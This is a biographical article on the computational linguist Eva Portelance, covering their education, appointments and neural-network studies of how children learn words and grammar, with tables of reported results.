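# Eva Portelance: career and research on how people and machines learn language

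## Education, posts and field of research

Eva Portelance is an assistant professor of machine learning at HEC Montréal, a business school in Montreal, and an associate member of Mila, the Quebec artificial intelligence institute. Their research combines AI and cognitive science, the study of how minds work. Portelance writes on their personal website, "I study how both humans and machines learn to understand language". A program that learns language can help test theories about how children learn it, and what linguists and psychologists know about children, who learn from far less material, may suggest how to build programs that need less. Judging by the publication list on the website's *Research* page, most of Portelance's work so far uses programs to study how children learn.

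### Education

Portelance earned an honours BA in linguistics and computer science from McGill University in Montreal in 2017, according to *Eva Portelance*, a speaker profile on the conference-talk site Underline. Their first listed publication, a 2016 study with the literary scholar Andrew Piper, is about prizewinning and bestselling books.

Portelance then completed a doctorate at Stanford University, advised jointly by Dan Jurafsky and Michael C. Frank. Jurafsky works on natural language processing, the branch of computer science that gets computers to handle human language, and co-wrote the field's standard textbook. Frank is a developmental psychologist who studies how children learn words and work out what speakers mean. Portelance belonged to both research groups and combined the two subjects in a dissertation, *Neural Network Approaches to the Study of Word Learning* (2022). Portelance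 began one of the projects from those years, on why children expect a new noun to name things of a particular shape, during an internship at Microsoft Research Montreal.

Other publications from the Stanford years are closer to traditional linguistics. A 2020 conference paper concerns Lithuanian sentences in which the speaker drops everything in the verb phrase except the verb, roughly as if an English speaker could answer "Did she read the book?" with "Read". This is a standard problem in generative linguistics, the tradition begun by Noam Chomsky that describes a language with a formal system that generates its sentences. Two technical manuscripts, which Portelance lists under 2018 and 2019, deal with how a program can use a formal grammar to work out the structure of a sentence and how it can learn the grammar. Timothy O'Donnell, a McGill linguist, co-wrote both. Portelance had therefore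 done some research within Chomsky's program before writing about what AI means for it.

### Posts and awards

After Stanford, Portelance returned to Montreal for a postdoctoral position at Mila and McGill with O'Donnell and Siva Reddy. O'Donnell builds mathematical models of how people learn and reuse the structures of their language. Reddy works on natural language processing, including systems that answer questions in conversation. The position was expected to last through December 2024, according to McLing, the blog of McGill's linguistics department, but Portelance left earlier for HEC Montréal.

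Portelance almost certainly made that move in June 2024. McLing announced that the new job had begun in June, and organisers at the Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM) billed Portelance as an "incoming Assistant Professor" for a talk on 4 June 2024. June is also the starting month in HEC Montréal's *Professors*, an advertisement for posts in several departments, including Portelance's, that begin on 1 June 2026. HEC Montréal is a business school that teaches mainly in French. A computational linguist can work there because its Department of Decision Sciences covers statistics, optimization and machine learning.

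As of late 2026 Portelance holds several other titles, which Mila's *Eva Portelance* gives in full. They are:

- Associate Academic Member of Mila, one of Canada's three national AI institutes.
- Adjunct Professor in Computer Science, by courtesy, at Université de Montréal, a large French-language university. A courtesy appointment attaches a professor to a second department while the main job stays where it is.
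- IVADO Professor. IVADO is an AI research consortium of five Quebec universities, and its professorships help them recruit. In the intake described in IVADO's *Professors shaping the future of artificial intelligence in Canada* (2025), each new professor gets up to $300,000 to start a research program.
- Canada CIFAR AI Chair.

The Canada CIFAR AI Chair is the newest of these. HEC Montréal's *Une chaire en IA Canada-CIFAR attribuée à Eva Portelance* (2026) announced it on 16 October 2026 as one of six new chairs. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, is a research organization that runs the program with federal money. The chair's stated subject is a dialogue between AI and cognitive science. Portelance is to use what is known about human language acquisition to improve AI systems, and to use AI models to advance theories of human learning and cognition. Her personal website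 describes the same question. Chairs come with five years of dedicated research funding, as Brooks (2025) explained in *CIFAR welcomes new and renewed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*, when an earlier group received theirs. The program is selective, but there were 143 chairs across Canada in May 2026, according to Davidson (2026) in *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent*. O'Donnell and Reddy each hold one.

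Some of Portelance's recent work does not involve children. The clearest example among the papers on their Mila profile is VinePPO (2025), a project led by Amirhossein Kazemnejad on training AI models to solve mathematical problems. A model may write out many steps before it gets any signal about whether the answer was right, so the training method needs a way to assign credit to individual steps. A common method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how promising each intermediate step is. Kazemnejad, Portelance and their colleagues found that these estimates were barely better than chance at ranking alternative steps. VinePPO drops the second network and instead has the model finish the problem several times from an intermediate step, then averages the results. On two standard sets of mathematical problems, it did better than PPO in as little as a third of the time.

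### Language models and how they learn

A language model is a program trained to assign probabilities to sequences of words, usually by predicting the next word. The two descriptions amount to the same thing, because the probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each taken in the context of the words before it:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

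Modern language models are neural networks, which are programs made of many adjustable numerical connections, set by training on examples rather than by written rules. The network turns each word of the context into a list of numbers, combines the lists, and produces a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The connections determine how much each number counts. They start out random, so the first predictions are no better than guesses.

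Training improves these networks in small steps. Suppose the text is "the dog chased the cat", and after "the dog chased the" the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.2. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. Linguists call this value the word's surprisal, and it is higher for less expected words. The training program then calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing the strength of each connection would reduce the penalty, and adjusts it accordingly. If "cat" now gets 0.3, the penalty falls to about 1.20. The program repeats this for the next word, and for millions or billions of words after it.

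Nobody tells the network what a noun is, or that verbs agree with their subjects, but learning such things can improve its predictions. After "the keys to the cabinet", a network that tracks only the nearest noun will predict "is" as the next word, which will usually be wrong, while one that keeps track of "keys" will predict "are". Whether the resulting pattern of connections counts as knowledge of grammar is disputed, but good prediction does require something that performs some of the same functions as grammar.

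The large models behind commercial chatbots are trained this way on trillions of words, then go through further stages that shape how they answer. Most of the networks in Portelance's studies of children are far smaller.

### Why children's learning is a puzzle

Language acquisition is the process by which children learn to understand and speak their first language. Most children say their first words around their first birthday, and by age four or five they use most of the sentence types in the language around them. Estimates of how much speech children hear vary widely between households, but a typical figure is several million words a year, or less than 100 million by age thirteen. A large language model may train on more than ten thousand times as many words.

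Children also get little correction. In 1970, Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon examined recorded conversations between parents and young children. They found that parents approved or disapproved of what a child said based on whether it was true, and mostly didn't correct grammar. For example, a mother would accept "he a girl" from a child talking about her. Later researchers pointed out that parents often repeat a faulty sentence in its correct form, which may work as a correction if the child notices. Still, children get much less correction than pupils in a language class.

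The deeper difficulty is that any finite set of sentences fits more than one grammar. In the textbook example, a child who hears "the man is happy" and "is the man happy?" could conclude that English forms questions by moving the first "is" to the front, or by moving the "is" of the main clause. The two rules give the same results for short sentences like these, but they differ for "the man who is tall is happy". The first rule produces "is the man who tall is happy?", while the second produces the correct question, "is the man who is tall happy?" In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama got three- to five-year-olds to ask such questions. The children made many mistakes, sometimes saying an extra "is", but never made the mistake that the first rule predicts.

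### Innate knowledge, and what a model can show

Chomsky argues that children never consider the wrong rule because they have innate knowledge specific to language, which he calls Universal Grammar. This includes the knowledge that grammatical rules depend on the structure of a sentence and not on the order of its words. His argument assumes that children seldom or never hear the sentences that would show them which rule is right. Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz challenged that assumption in 2002. They found that such sentences were not especially rare in the texts they searched, and argued that nobody had shown that children lack this evidence.

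Everyone in this debate agrees that children bring something to the task, since a rabbit raised in the same house does not learn English. They disagree about whether this something is specific to language. Chomsky's opponents think that general abilities may be enough: memory, a grasp of other people's intentions, and above all a talent for picking up statistical patterns. Infants do have that talent. In 1996 Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport played eight-month-olds two minutes of an unbroken stream of invented syllables. Afterwards the infants could tell the "words" in it from syllable sequences that straddled a word boundary, and the only clue was how often one syllable followed another. The grammar of questions is much more complex, though, and the experiment doesn't show how much of a language children could learn with the same talent.

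Neural networks are useful here because they are statistical learners that researchers can build to their own specifications. Researchers have used them this way since at least 1986, when David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained one to turn English verbs into their past tense. Although the network had no written rule for adding "-ed", for a while it treated irregular verbs as regular, much as children say "goed" after having said "went". Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that the network often failed on unfamiliar verbs. They also attributed the childlike errors to the training schedule. Rumelhart and McClelland had begun with a handful of mostly irregular verbs and then added hundreds of others, most of them regular, all at once, which is not how a child's vocabulary grows. The same two concerns, about what the network actually learned and whether its training resembles a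 child's experience, apply to nearly every study since.

A successful model is evidence for only a fairly narrow claim. Suppose a linguist holds that nobody could learn a certain rule from what children hear without some particular innate knowledge. If a network without that knowledge learns the rule from comparable input, the linguist is wrong about what is possible, but children might still have that knowledge and use it. In their 2024 study of words such as "and", "or" and "behind", whose abstract appears on the Mila profile, Portelance, Frank and Jurafsky are careful to offer their results as "proof-of-concept evidence" that a general statistical learner can acquire such meanings. A failure would prove even less, since the network might have lacked something unrelated to grammar, such as a better memory or a view of what the speaker was pointing at.

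The phrase "without innate knowledge" also needs qualifying, because no network starts out entirely neutral. Even before it has seen any text, a network that reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running summary is set up to learn some patterns more easily than others. A critic can fairly ask whether its design implicitly supplies the kind of innate knowledge that Universal Grammar openly assumes. The usual reply is that these leanings are not specific to language, since engineers use the same designs for other sequences, such as sensor readings and prices.

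Researchers can match a model's input to a child's more easily than they can match its design to a child's mind. A model that needed trillions of words from the web is weak evidence about how a three-year-old learns language, so researchers studying children's learning often train small networks on transcripts of what adults say to young children. Others add pictures, because children can usually see some of what the adults are talking about.

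## Doctoral work at Stanford: how children learn words

During their doctorate, which ended with a 2022 dissertation, Portelance trained some networks on speech to children and others on pictures. Their doctoral work on words covered why children learn some words earlier than others, why children expect a new noun to name things of the same shape, and how children could learn words such as "or" and "behind", which don't name anything a parent can point to. The paper on "or" and "behind" came out as a preprint in 2023 and in the journal *Cognitive Science* in 2024.

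### When children learn particular words

Children learning English usually say "ball" and "dog" long before "if" and "beside". The order varies little from child to child, so researchers look for properties of words that predict it. They usually define a word's age of acquisition as the age at which half of children say it. The best single predictor is typically frequency, with children tending to say words earlier if they hear them more often. Words for concrete things also come early, as Braginsky, Yurovsky and colleagues (2019) found in *Consistency and Variability in Children's Word Learning Across Languages*.

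A count of how often a word occurs leaves out the words around it. "Dumpty" is rare, but after "humpty" almost nothing else is possible. Surprisal captures the difference:

surprisal(w) = −log₂ P(w | context)

With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. A word with a probability of 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits, because 4 is 2², and a word with a probability of 1/1024 has 10 bits, because 1024 is 2¹⁰. The same word has a different surprisal in each place it occurs, so Portelance takes the average:

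average surprisal(w) = (1/n) × [−log₂ P(w | context₁) − … − log₂ P(w | contextₙ)]

A word that occurs just twice, once at each of those two probabilities, has an average surprisal of 6 bits.

In *Predicting Age of Acquisition in Early Word Learning Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, Portelance, Degen and Frank (2020) tested whether this average predicts when children learn a word. They trained a small LSTM (long short-term memory) network on more than 6.5 million words that adults had said to 39 English-speaking children. The transcripts came from CHILDES, a public archive of recorded family conversations. An LSTM is a type of recurrent network that learns what to keep in its running summary of a sentence and what to discard. To measure when children learn words, they used checklists on which American parents had marked the words their child could say, at ages 16 to 30 months. This gave them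 314 words: 189 nouns, 91 predicates (verbs, adjectives and adverbs) and 34 function words, the small closed class that includes "the", "if" and "of".

They then fitted an equation to all the words but one, used it to predict the age of acquisition of the missing word, and repeated this for every word. The average errors were:

| Information used | Average error (months) |
|---|---|
| None: the same age for every word | 2.35 |
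| Surprisal | 2.12 |
| Frequency | 2.00 |
| Surprisal and frequency | 2.00 |
| Frequency and other properties | 1.92 |
| Surprisal, frequency and other properties | 1.88 |

Every row except the first also includes the word's class. The "other properties" are the word's number of speech sounds, its concreteness, its emotional tone and how strongly people associate it with babies.

Surprisal adds little overall. In the last row it reduced the error by 0.04 months, or about a day, although a statistical test on the full set of words found that its contribution was unlikely to be due to chance. The gain came mostly from function words, where the error fell by 0.22 months, almost a week, and predicates, where it fell by 0.08 months. For nouns the error rose very slightly. Children learned less predictable function words and predicates later. Portelance and colleagues suggest that nouns are different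 because a child can often see what they name. A child has to learn a word like "if" mostly from the sentences around it. On a five-point scale of concreteness, the nouns averaged 4.86 and the function words 2.71.

Portelance, Duan and colleagues (2023) extended the test to English, French, Spanish, German and Mandarin in *Predicting Age of Acquisition for Children's Early Vocabulary in Five Languages*. They compared LSTMs with n-gram models, which estimate the next word by counting what has followed the previous word or few words in the training text. Surprisal from the LSTMs generally predicted age of acquisition better, which suggests that using more of the sentence as context helps. As before, with frequency and concreteness taken into account, children learned predicates and function words, but not nouns, earlier when they were more predictable.

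The 2023 study also compared the same word across languages. Children said a predicate earlier in languages where it was more predictable. This is better evidence than the English result because the word's meaning stays roughly constant, so the difficulty of the idea can't explain why children say it earlier in one language than in another. Other differences in how the languages use the word could still explain it.

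These results don't show that children learn words by predicting them. Average surprisal describes the speech that children hear, as measured by a network that has already finished training. A predictable word often sits in a familiar phrase, which may help a child pick it out of speech or work out its meaning, so a child who never predicted anything could still learn it early. Portelance, Degen and Frank say they don't offer the LSTM as a model of how children process sentences. They also point out that their text pools speech to many children, some older than those in the checklists.

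A more direct test is to look at the order in which a network itself learns words. Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen did this in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021). They trained four language models on books and Wikipedia, and recorded when each one learned to predict 611 words from the same parents' checklist. Five properties of the words, above all frequency, accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation in the models and 43 percent in children. Concreteness had no significant effect on the models. The models' first words included "a", "and" and "for", and their last included "giraffe", "pancake" and "zebra". Some of this contrast must come from the training text, since encyclopedias rarely mention pancakes. Still, it's hard to reconcile with the idea that children learn their first words by prediction alone.

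Later work has mostly looked at other properties of words. *Predicting ages of acquisition for children's early vocabulary across 27 languages* (Tan, Loukatou and colleagues, 2024) used checklists for almost 84,000 children and ten predictors, not including surprisal. Frequency and concreteness again had the largest effects. Children were later to learn words that tended to occur in longer sentences, especially function words, which fits the idea that context matters most for function words. But a measure of the variety of grammatical patterns around a word had no reliable effect.

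Parents often say a noun on its own and then repeat it, as in "Dog! See the dog?" *Word Repetition and Isolation are Intertwined in Children's Early Language Experiences* (2024) reports that children learn nouns earlier if they hear them more often in such clusters, even after allowing for how often the noun occurs alone or in repetitions. Portelance's LSTM could not capture this pattern because it processed each utterance separately and in shuffled order, so the first "dog" did not make the second more predictable.

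### The shape bias

If an adult shows a two-year-old an unfamiliar object, calls it a "dax" and asks for another dax, the child will usually choose an object with the same shape over one with the same colour or texture. Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones described this shape bias in 1988. It generally appears around age two and grows stronger.

One common explanation is based on the child's vocabulary. Bowls share a shape, as do cups and spoons, and a child who knows enough such nouns may expect the next one to name things that share a shape too. Another explanation is that children learn about objects as well as words, and come to know that shape is a good guide to what kind of thing an object is. Both explanations assume that the adults around the child already sort objects largely by shape, and neither explains how languages came to do so.

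In *The Emergence of the Shape Bias Results from Communicative Efficiency*, Portelance, Frank and colleagues (2021) tried to explain the shape bias by what speakers need to tell apart. A vocabulary with more distinctions causes fewer misunderstandings, but it is also harder to learn and use. An efficient vocabulary best balances the two, so it should have fine distinctions where people often need them and coarse ones elsewhere. If people often need to distinguish objects by shape, their nouns should come to group objects by shape.

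The researchers tested this with pairs of neural networks that had to invent a code. They used 33,000 computer-generated pictures of single objects, in ten shapes, eight colours, two materials and two sizes. In each game, one network received a picture and produced a string of initially meaningless symbols. The other received the string and four pictures, one showing the same object from a different viewpoint and three showing other objects. Training rewarded the first network when the second chose correctly. The change of viewpoint was necessary because, with identical pictures, the networks tended to encode the object's position rather than its appearance.

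In some games, the four objects had the same colour, material and size and differed only in shape. Portelance and colleagues varied the share of these "shape games" and drew the objects for the rest at random. When all the games were random, the networks' code mostly described colour. As the share of shape games rose, the networks got better at telling shapes apart and worse at telling colours apart, and eventually they had a strong shape bias.

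This happens because a code for shape alone works almost as well in random games as a code for colour alone. The chance that none of the three other objects has the target's shape is about 0.9³, or 73 percent. A pair using only shape, and guessing in the remaining games, would succeed about 86 percent of the time overall. A pair using only colour would succeed about 83 percent of the time. The networks can therefore settle on whichever feature they pick up more easily, and the fixed vision system that Portelance and colleagues used tended to register colour. If 40 percent of the games are shape games, however, the shape code would succeed about 92 percent of the time and the colour code only about 60 percent.

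A second experiment tested whether the shape bias would last once a language had it. The researchers started with networks trained on 40 percent shape games and had each generation learn partly by playing with the one before, for 14 generations. The bias persisted when shape games continued at the same rate. But learning from "parents" with a shape bias was not enough to preserve it. When later generations played only random games, the bias disappeared and the networks were drifting back towards colour.

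The vocabulary explanation still has good support. In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018), Reuben Feinman and Brenden Lake found that simple networks can acquire a shape bias from a fairly small number of categories and examples. The bias also developed in step with the networks' vocabulary, as it does in toddlers. But in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017), Felix Hill and colleagues found that their network became biased towards colour when they taught it eight shape words and eight colour words. It showed a notable shape bias only after they taught it 20 shape words and no colour words. Vocabulary can therefore produce a shape bias, but it may need to be heavily weighted towards shape. Communicative need is one possible reason why a real vocabulary would be.

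In *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021), Xenia Ohmer and colleagues gave communicating networks vision systems that favoured colour, size or shape, and the codes the networks developed largely followed that preference. A shape bias in human vision could therefore have produced shape-based nouns without any special need to communicate about shape. But the 2021 experiment shows that such a need can override perception, since its networks ended up describing shape even though their vision favoured colour.

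Children's shape bias is strongest for manufactured objects, whose shape often determines their use, as with a hammer, and it weakens or disappears for foods and substances. This pattern also fits an explanation based on communicative need, but not one based on a general preference for shape. Portelance and colleagues left testing whether their networks could acquire a bias that depends on the kind of object for future work.

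The main weakness is that the researchers chose the share of shape games themselves. Nobody has established how often a family needs to pick out one object from others that differ only in shape, and choosing objects at random would almost never produce such a situation. The experiment also didn't test whether the networks extend a new word to new objects, which is what defines the bias in children. The test pictures were new, but they showed the same 320 kinds of object as the training pictures. Lukas Galke and Limor Raviv, in *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), point out that networks that invent codes tend to use the longest messages available, because these are easier to tell apart, whereas people shorten the words they use most. This weakens the argument about efficiency, because the networks face no penalty for effort.

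### Function words

Words like "or" are hard to learn partly because, unlike "dog", their meanings can't be shown in a picture. Theories of how children learn such words often assume some innate knowledge. Stephen Crain argues that children are born with the logic behind "or". His evidence is that in many experiments young children accept the inclusive "or" of logic, which allows both options, even though they mostly hear the exclusive "or", which means one but not both, as in "soup or salad" on a menu. On the opposing, usage-based view, children learn these words through experience, using general abilities, and learn the more frequent ones first. Children do learn "and" before "or", "behind" before "in front of", and "more" before "fewer" or "less", and in each case they hear the earlier word more often.

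In *Learning the meanings of function words from grounded language* (2024), Portelance, Frank and Jurafsky tested whether a network with no built-in logic could learn these six words through visual grounding, which means learning language together with images. They used CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. Its training set has 70,000 pictures and about 700,000 questions, such as "Are there more red cubes than metal spheres?"

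Drew Hudson and Christopher Manning had built the network, called MAC, in 2018 to answer questions about pictures. In each of four steps, it gives more weight to some words of the question, then uses those words to decide which parts of the picture to weight. It then produces a one-word answer, which the training program compares with the correct one. Nothing in the training data defines "behind", so the network has to develop something that works like a meaning, which it does because this improves its answers.

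The researchers trained five copies of the network from different random starting points, and these answered almost 98 percent of CLEVR's held-out questions correctly. A network might do that by exploiting the questions' fixed wording, so the researchers wrote tens of thousands of new questions in forms the network had never seen, such as "Is the X behind the Y?", with every possible combination of objects.

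The networks learned "behind" and "in front of" equally well, and did better when the two objects were farther apart. In CLEVR, an object counts as behind another even if it is only slightly farther back, but the networks learned a graded meaning, closer to the way people use the words. They also learned graded meanings for "more" and "fewer". They were right over 75 percent of the time when the two numbers differed, and more often when the difference was large, but they did worse than chance when the numbers were equal. The researchers suspected interference from questions about whether there was "the same number" of two things, but removing those from training didn't help. A likelier cause is that CLEVR seldom uses "more" or "fewer" when the numbers are equal.

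The results for "or" are the most surprising. Every "or" in the training data is inclusive, and at first the networks understood it that way. Later in training they increasingly answered "no" when both parts were true, and three of the five came to prefer the exclusive reading. When the researchers removed every question containing "and", four of five networks preferred the inclusive reading, which made up about 70 percent of the answers. Linguists in the tradition of the philosopher Paul Grice similarly argue that listeners reach the exclusive reading by reasoning that the speaker would have said "and" if both parts were true. Portelance and colleagues take their result as early evidence that a network can become sensitive to what a speaker might have said instead. Five networks is a small sample for such a claim, though, and their results varied a great deal.

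To test the role of frequency, the researchers removed training questions until the balance within each pair roughly matched speech to children in CHILDES, then trained five new networks.

| Word | Uses in full training set | Uses after matching | Effect on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| and | 81,506 | 81,506 | About the same |
| or | 63,214 | 8,610 | No worse |
| behind | 147,409 | 113,881 | About the same |
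| in front of | 147,506 | 39,260 | Fell to about chance |
| more | 11,570 | 11,570 | About the same |
| fewer | 11,851 | 105 | Slightly worse |

For the spatial and number words, the networks now had more trouble with the word that children learn later. This supports the usage-based view, but frequency can't be the whole explanation. When "more" and "fewer" were equally common, the networks had still learned "more" slightly earlier. They also now learned a reasonable meaning for "fewer" from 105 uses but failed on "in front of" with almost 40,000. Portelance and colleagues suggest that "fewer" was easier because its questions always have a yes-or-no answer. Being rare did not make "or" harder to learn, and all five networks now preferred the inclusive reading. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition from "and" produces the exclusive reading, because "and" was now more than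 nine times as common as "or".

CLEVR also differs greatly from a child's experience. Its questions come from templates with a small vocabulary, and "or" appears only in questions that ask for a number. The networks received the correct answer to every question and went through the set 25 times. Portelance and colleagues reply that the answers never include a word's meaning, and that children get comparable indirect evidence when someone misunderstands them. They also cite a 2023 study in which Atticus Geiger, Alexandra Carstensen, Frank and Christopher Potts found that networks could learn the relation "same" with or without being given correct answers.

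## Postdoctoral work at Mila and McGill: learning grammar and meaning together

As a postdoctoral researcher in Montreal, Portelance turned from studying how children learn words to studying how they learn grammar. The main project, with Reddy and O'Donnell, was a neural network that learns grammar and meaning together from pictures and simple sentences. Portelance had also been writing with the linguist Masoud Jasbi about what, if anything, researchers can learn about children from such networks.

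### Proofs and hypotheses

Portelance and Jasbi posted *The Roles of Neural Networks in Language Acquisition* as a preprint in 2023, and *Language and Linguistics Compass* published it in 2024. They discuss two uses for neural networks. One is to provide a proof of concept that something can be learned without innate linguistic knowledge, as in the function-word study. The other is to generate hypotheses. Researchers study how a network learns and what helps or hinders it, then propose a new theory of how children learn.

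The usual objection is that networks and children differ too much in how much language they receive and in their built-in biases. In *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition* (2022), Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman therefore call for models with no significant advantage over a child, so that a model's success would show what a child could learn.

How much the objection matters depends on the claim at stake. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) distinguishes the strong claim that nobody could learn grammar from examples without innate linguistic knowledge from the weaker claim that children don't hear enough of the right sentences to do so. A model trained on an enormous amount of text can be evidence against the strong claim, but it has little bearing on the weaker one.

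Portelance, Reddy and O'Donnell (2024) write in *Reframing linguistic bootstrapping as joint inference using visually-grounded grammar induction models* that Portelance and Jasbi accept this limit on a proof of concept and consider generating hypotheses the more interesting use. This is reasonable, since researchers have to test a hypothesis on children anyway, and a model that only partly resembles children can still suggest a good one. But it also means the model can establish less by itself. *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025) counts Portelance and Jasbi among those who hold the middle position that language models are very informative about language without being a complete theory of it.

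Other researchers have tried to make the search for hypotheses more orderly. *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024) proposes using language models somewhat as biologists use laboratory animals. Researchers choose a topic, check that the model meets the preconditions for studying it, and reproduce known experimental results before simulating anything new. Its worked example is how children learn that English allows both "give the dog a ball" and "give a ball to the dog".

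### Earlier work on grammar induction

Grammar induction means learning word categories and the rules for combining them from sentences without grammatical labels. Portelance first worked on it with O'Donnell, years before the postdoctoral position. In *Grammar Induction for Minimalist Grammars using Variational Bayesian Inference*, Portelance, Bruno and colleagues (2017) used a formal version of Chomsky's Minimalist Program, the framework behind much current research on sentence structure.

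In a minimalist grammar, each dictionary entry lists what a word needs, and two operations, merge and move, combine the words. In "what did you see?", "see" needs two noun phrases, so it merges with "what" and "you". "What" also has a feature that it can satisfy only at the front of the question, so move puts it there. Each entry has a probability, and the probability of an analysis is the product of the probabilities of its entries.

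A learner hears sentences but not their analyses, so it has to work out both the analyses and the probabilities. An exact calculation is impossible in practice, so the method alternates between two steps. It uses its current probabilities to weigh the possible analyses of each sentence, then updates the probabilities according to how often each entry appears in those analyses. The learner has merge and move from the start, so it begins with a good deal of Chomsky's theory.

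In 2023 Portelance returned to grammar induction with a more practical aim. *Grammar induction pretraining for language modeling in low resource contexts* (Chen and Portelance, 2023) tested whether an induced grammar could help a language model that has little text to learn from. It was an entry in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on limited text, in this case 10 million words. Chen and Portelance trained a grammar-induction network on about a tenth of the text. The network represented each word as a list of numbers that should reflect the word's grammatical behaviour, and they used these lists as the starting point for a language model. For comparison, they trained an otherwise identical model that started with random lists.

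The grammar didn't help. On BLiMP, a test of whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one, the model with the grammar scored 64.4 percent and the one without it scored 64.8. Their averages on the other three sets of tests were also close. Both models did better on BLiMP than the organisers' own, which Chen and Portelance attribute to how they split the text into words and to their training settings.

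In an apparent exception, the model with the grammar scored 82.9 percent against 67.5 on questions in which it had to front the right auxiliary verb, as in "is the man who is tall happy?" But the organisers' model, which had no such grammar, scored 80.3, and the grammar model did worse by 12.5 points on one test of whether an answer fits its question. Chen and Portelance list a single random starting point for these models, so differences of this size on individual tests may be chance. The experiment was also a weak test of the idea, because the language model received only the word lists, without the rules for combining words, and further training could overwrite those lists.

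### Two kinds of bootstrapping

Bootstrapping means using knowledge of one part of language to learn another. In semantic bootstrapping, which Steven Pinker proposed in 1984, children start from meaning. A child who already distinguishes things from actions can group the words that name people and objects, notice where those words occur in sentences, and so form the category of noun. The child can later add words such as "idea", which name nothing visible, because they occur in the same positions. Consistent with this proposal, children's first nouns mostly name physical objects and their first verbs mostly name actions.

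Syntactic bootstrapping works in the other direction, from sentence structure to meaning. Lila Gleitman argued in 1990 that children can't settle what a verb means just by watching the world, since whenever a dog chases a cat, the cat is also fleeing. The structure of the sentence narrows the options. Sylvia Yuan, Cynthia Fisher and Jesse Snedeker tested this in 2012 with the invented verb "gorp". If a toddler sees one scene with a person acting on somebody else and another with a person acting alone, "She's gorping her!" should lead the child to the first scene, because the sentence mentions two participants. "She's gorping!" mentions only one, so it gives the child no such reason to choose that scene.

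The two theories are compatible, and Pinker's includes a later stage much like Gleitman's. But each assumes that children learn one thing first and use it to learn the other. Portelance and colleagues propose that both effects come from joint learning, in which a child learns grammar and meaning at the same time and uses each to narrow the possibilities for the other. If a child guesses that "the ball" is a phrase, it is easier to find what the phrase refers to, and seeing a ball makes the guess more credible.

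Omri Abend and colleagues had built a model with some of these properties in 2017. It learned grammar and word meanings together, and syntactic bootstrapping emerged without anyone adding it as a separate strategy. But they gave the model each sentence's meaning in logical notation. Portelance, Reddy and O'Donnell gave their network pictures instead, so it had to learn meanings as well.

### How the joint model learns

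The training material was Abstract Scenes, 10,020 clip-art pictures in the style of a children's book, with six sentences for each. Most of the pictures show two children, Mike and Jenny, and a typical sentence is "Jenny puts the pizza beside the pie." Earlier studies had used photographs with captions such as "a man sitting on a park bench". Such captions often lack a main verb, which is a serious gap for research on bootstrapping because much of it concerns verbs.

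The first part of the model is a probabilistic grammar. Its rules divide a phrase into two smaller units or turn a word category into a word, and each rule has a probability. The model may use up to 30 categories for phrases and 60 for words, but these begin as empty slots. Nothing marks one of them as "noun". The probability of a tree, meaning one way of dividing a sentence into phrases, is the product of the probabilities of its rules. The probability of the sentence is the sum over all its possible trees:

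P(sentence | z) = P(tree₁ | z) + P(tree₂ | z) + …

The variable z is a list of numbers that all the rules in a sentence share. In a plain probabilistic grammar, the choice of one rule doesn't affect the probabilities of rules elsewhere in the tree, so a verb such as "eat" couldn't make "pizza" a more likely object. The shared variable lets the parts of a sentence influence one another. Yoon Kim, Chris Dyer and Alexander Rush introduced it in 2019, and it made it possible to solve a problem on which most earlier attempts had failed. The model's grammar loss is low when the grammar gives the training sentences high probabilities.

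The second part matches phrases to pictures. A vision network first turns each picture into a list of numbers. The researchers trained it on the clip art alone, without the names of any objects, because names would have brought language in early. Another network encodes every sequence of words that could be a phrase. Training then rewards a phrase for being more similar to its own picture than to a picture from elsewhere in the data, and it rewards the picture for being more similar to its own phrase than to a stray one:

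penalty = max(0, sim(phrase, other picture) − sim(phrase, own picture) + margin) + max(0, sim(other phrase, own picture) − sim(phrase, own picture) + margin)

Suppose the margin is 0.2 and the phrase has a similarity of 0.5 to its own picture. If its similarity to the other picture is 0.4, the first term is 0.1. If that similarity is 0.3 or less, the first term is zero.

The grammar enters because the model weights each penalty by the probability that the words form a phrase. "Jenny kicks Mike" divides into either "Jenny" and "kicks Mike" or "Jenny kicks" and "Mike". If the grammar gives the first division a probability of 0.003 and the second 0.001, then "kicks Mike" is a phrase with probability 0.003/0.004, or 75 percent, and its penalty counts three times as much as that of "Jenny kicks". The model can reduce the total by improving its picture of what a phrase means, or by changing the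 grammar to favour phrases that match pictures well. The joint loss is simply the sum of the two parts:

joint loss = grammar loss + matching loss

To find out whether learning both together matters, the researchers trained three other versions:

- The semantics-first model spent the first half of training matching whole sentences to pictures, with no grammar, then switched to the joint loss.
- The syntax-first model spent the first half on the grammar alone, without pictures, then made the same switch.
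- The visual-labels model used the joint loss throughout, but received the exact position of every figure and object, along with the children's poses and facial expressions, in place of the vision network's output.

### Results for grammar

The first test compared each model's trees for 833 new sentences with reference parses from the Berkeley Neural Parser, a program trained on sentences that people had analysed. An F1 score of 1 means that the two sets of trees contain exactly the same phrases, and 0 means that they share none. The researchers trained each model five times. They also scored two fixed rules that involve no learning, one that always branches to the right, as in [Jenny [throws [the ball]]], and one that always branches to the left. The preprint gives these averages:

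| Model or rule | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Joint learning | 0.90 |
| Visual labels | 0.87 |
| Always branch right | 0.85 |
| Semantics first | 0.75 |
| Syntax first | 0.42 |
| Always branch left | 0.08 |

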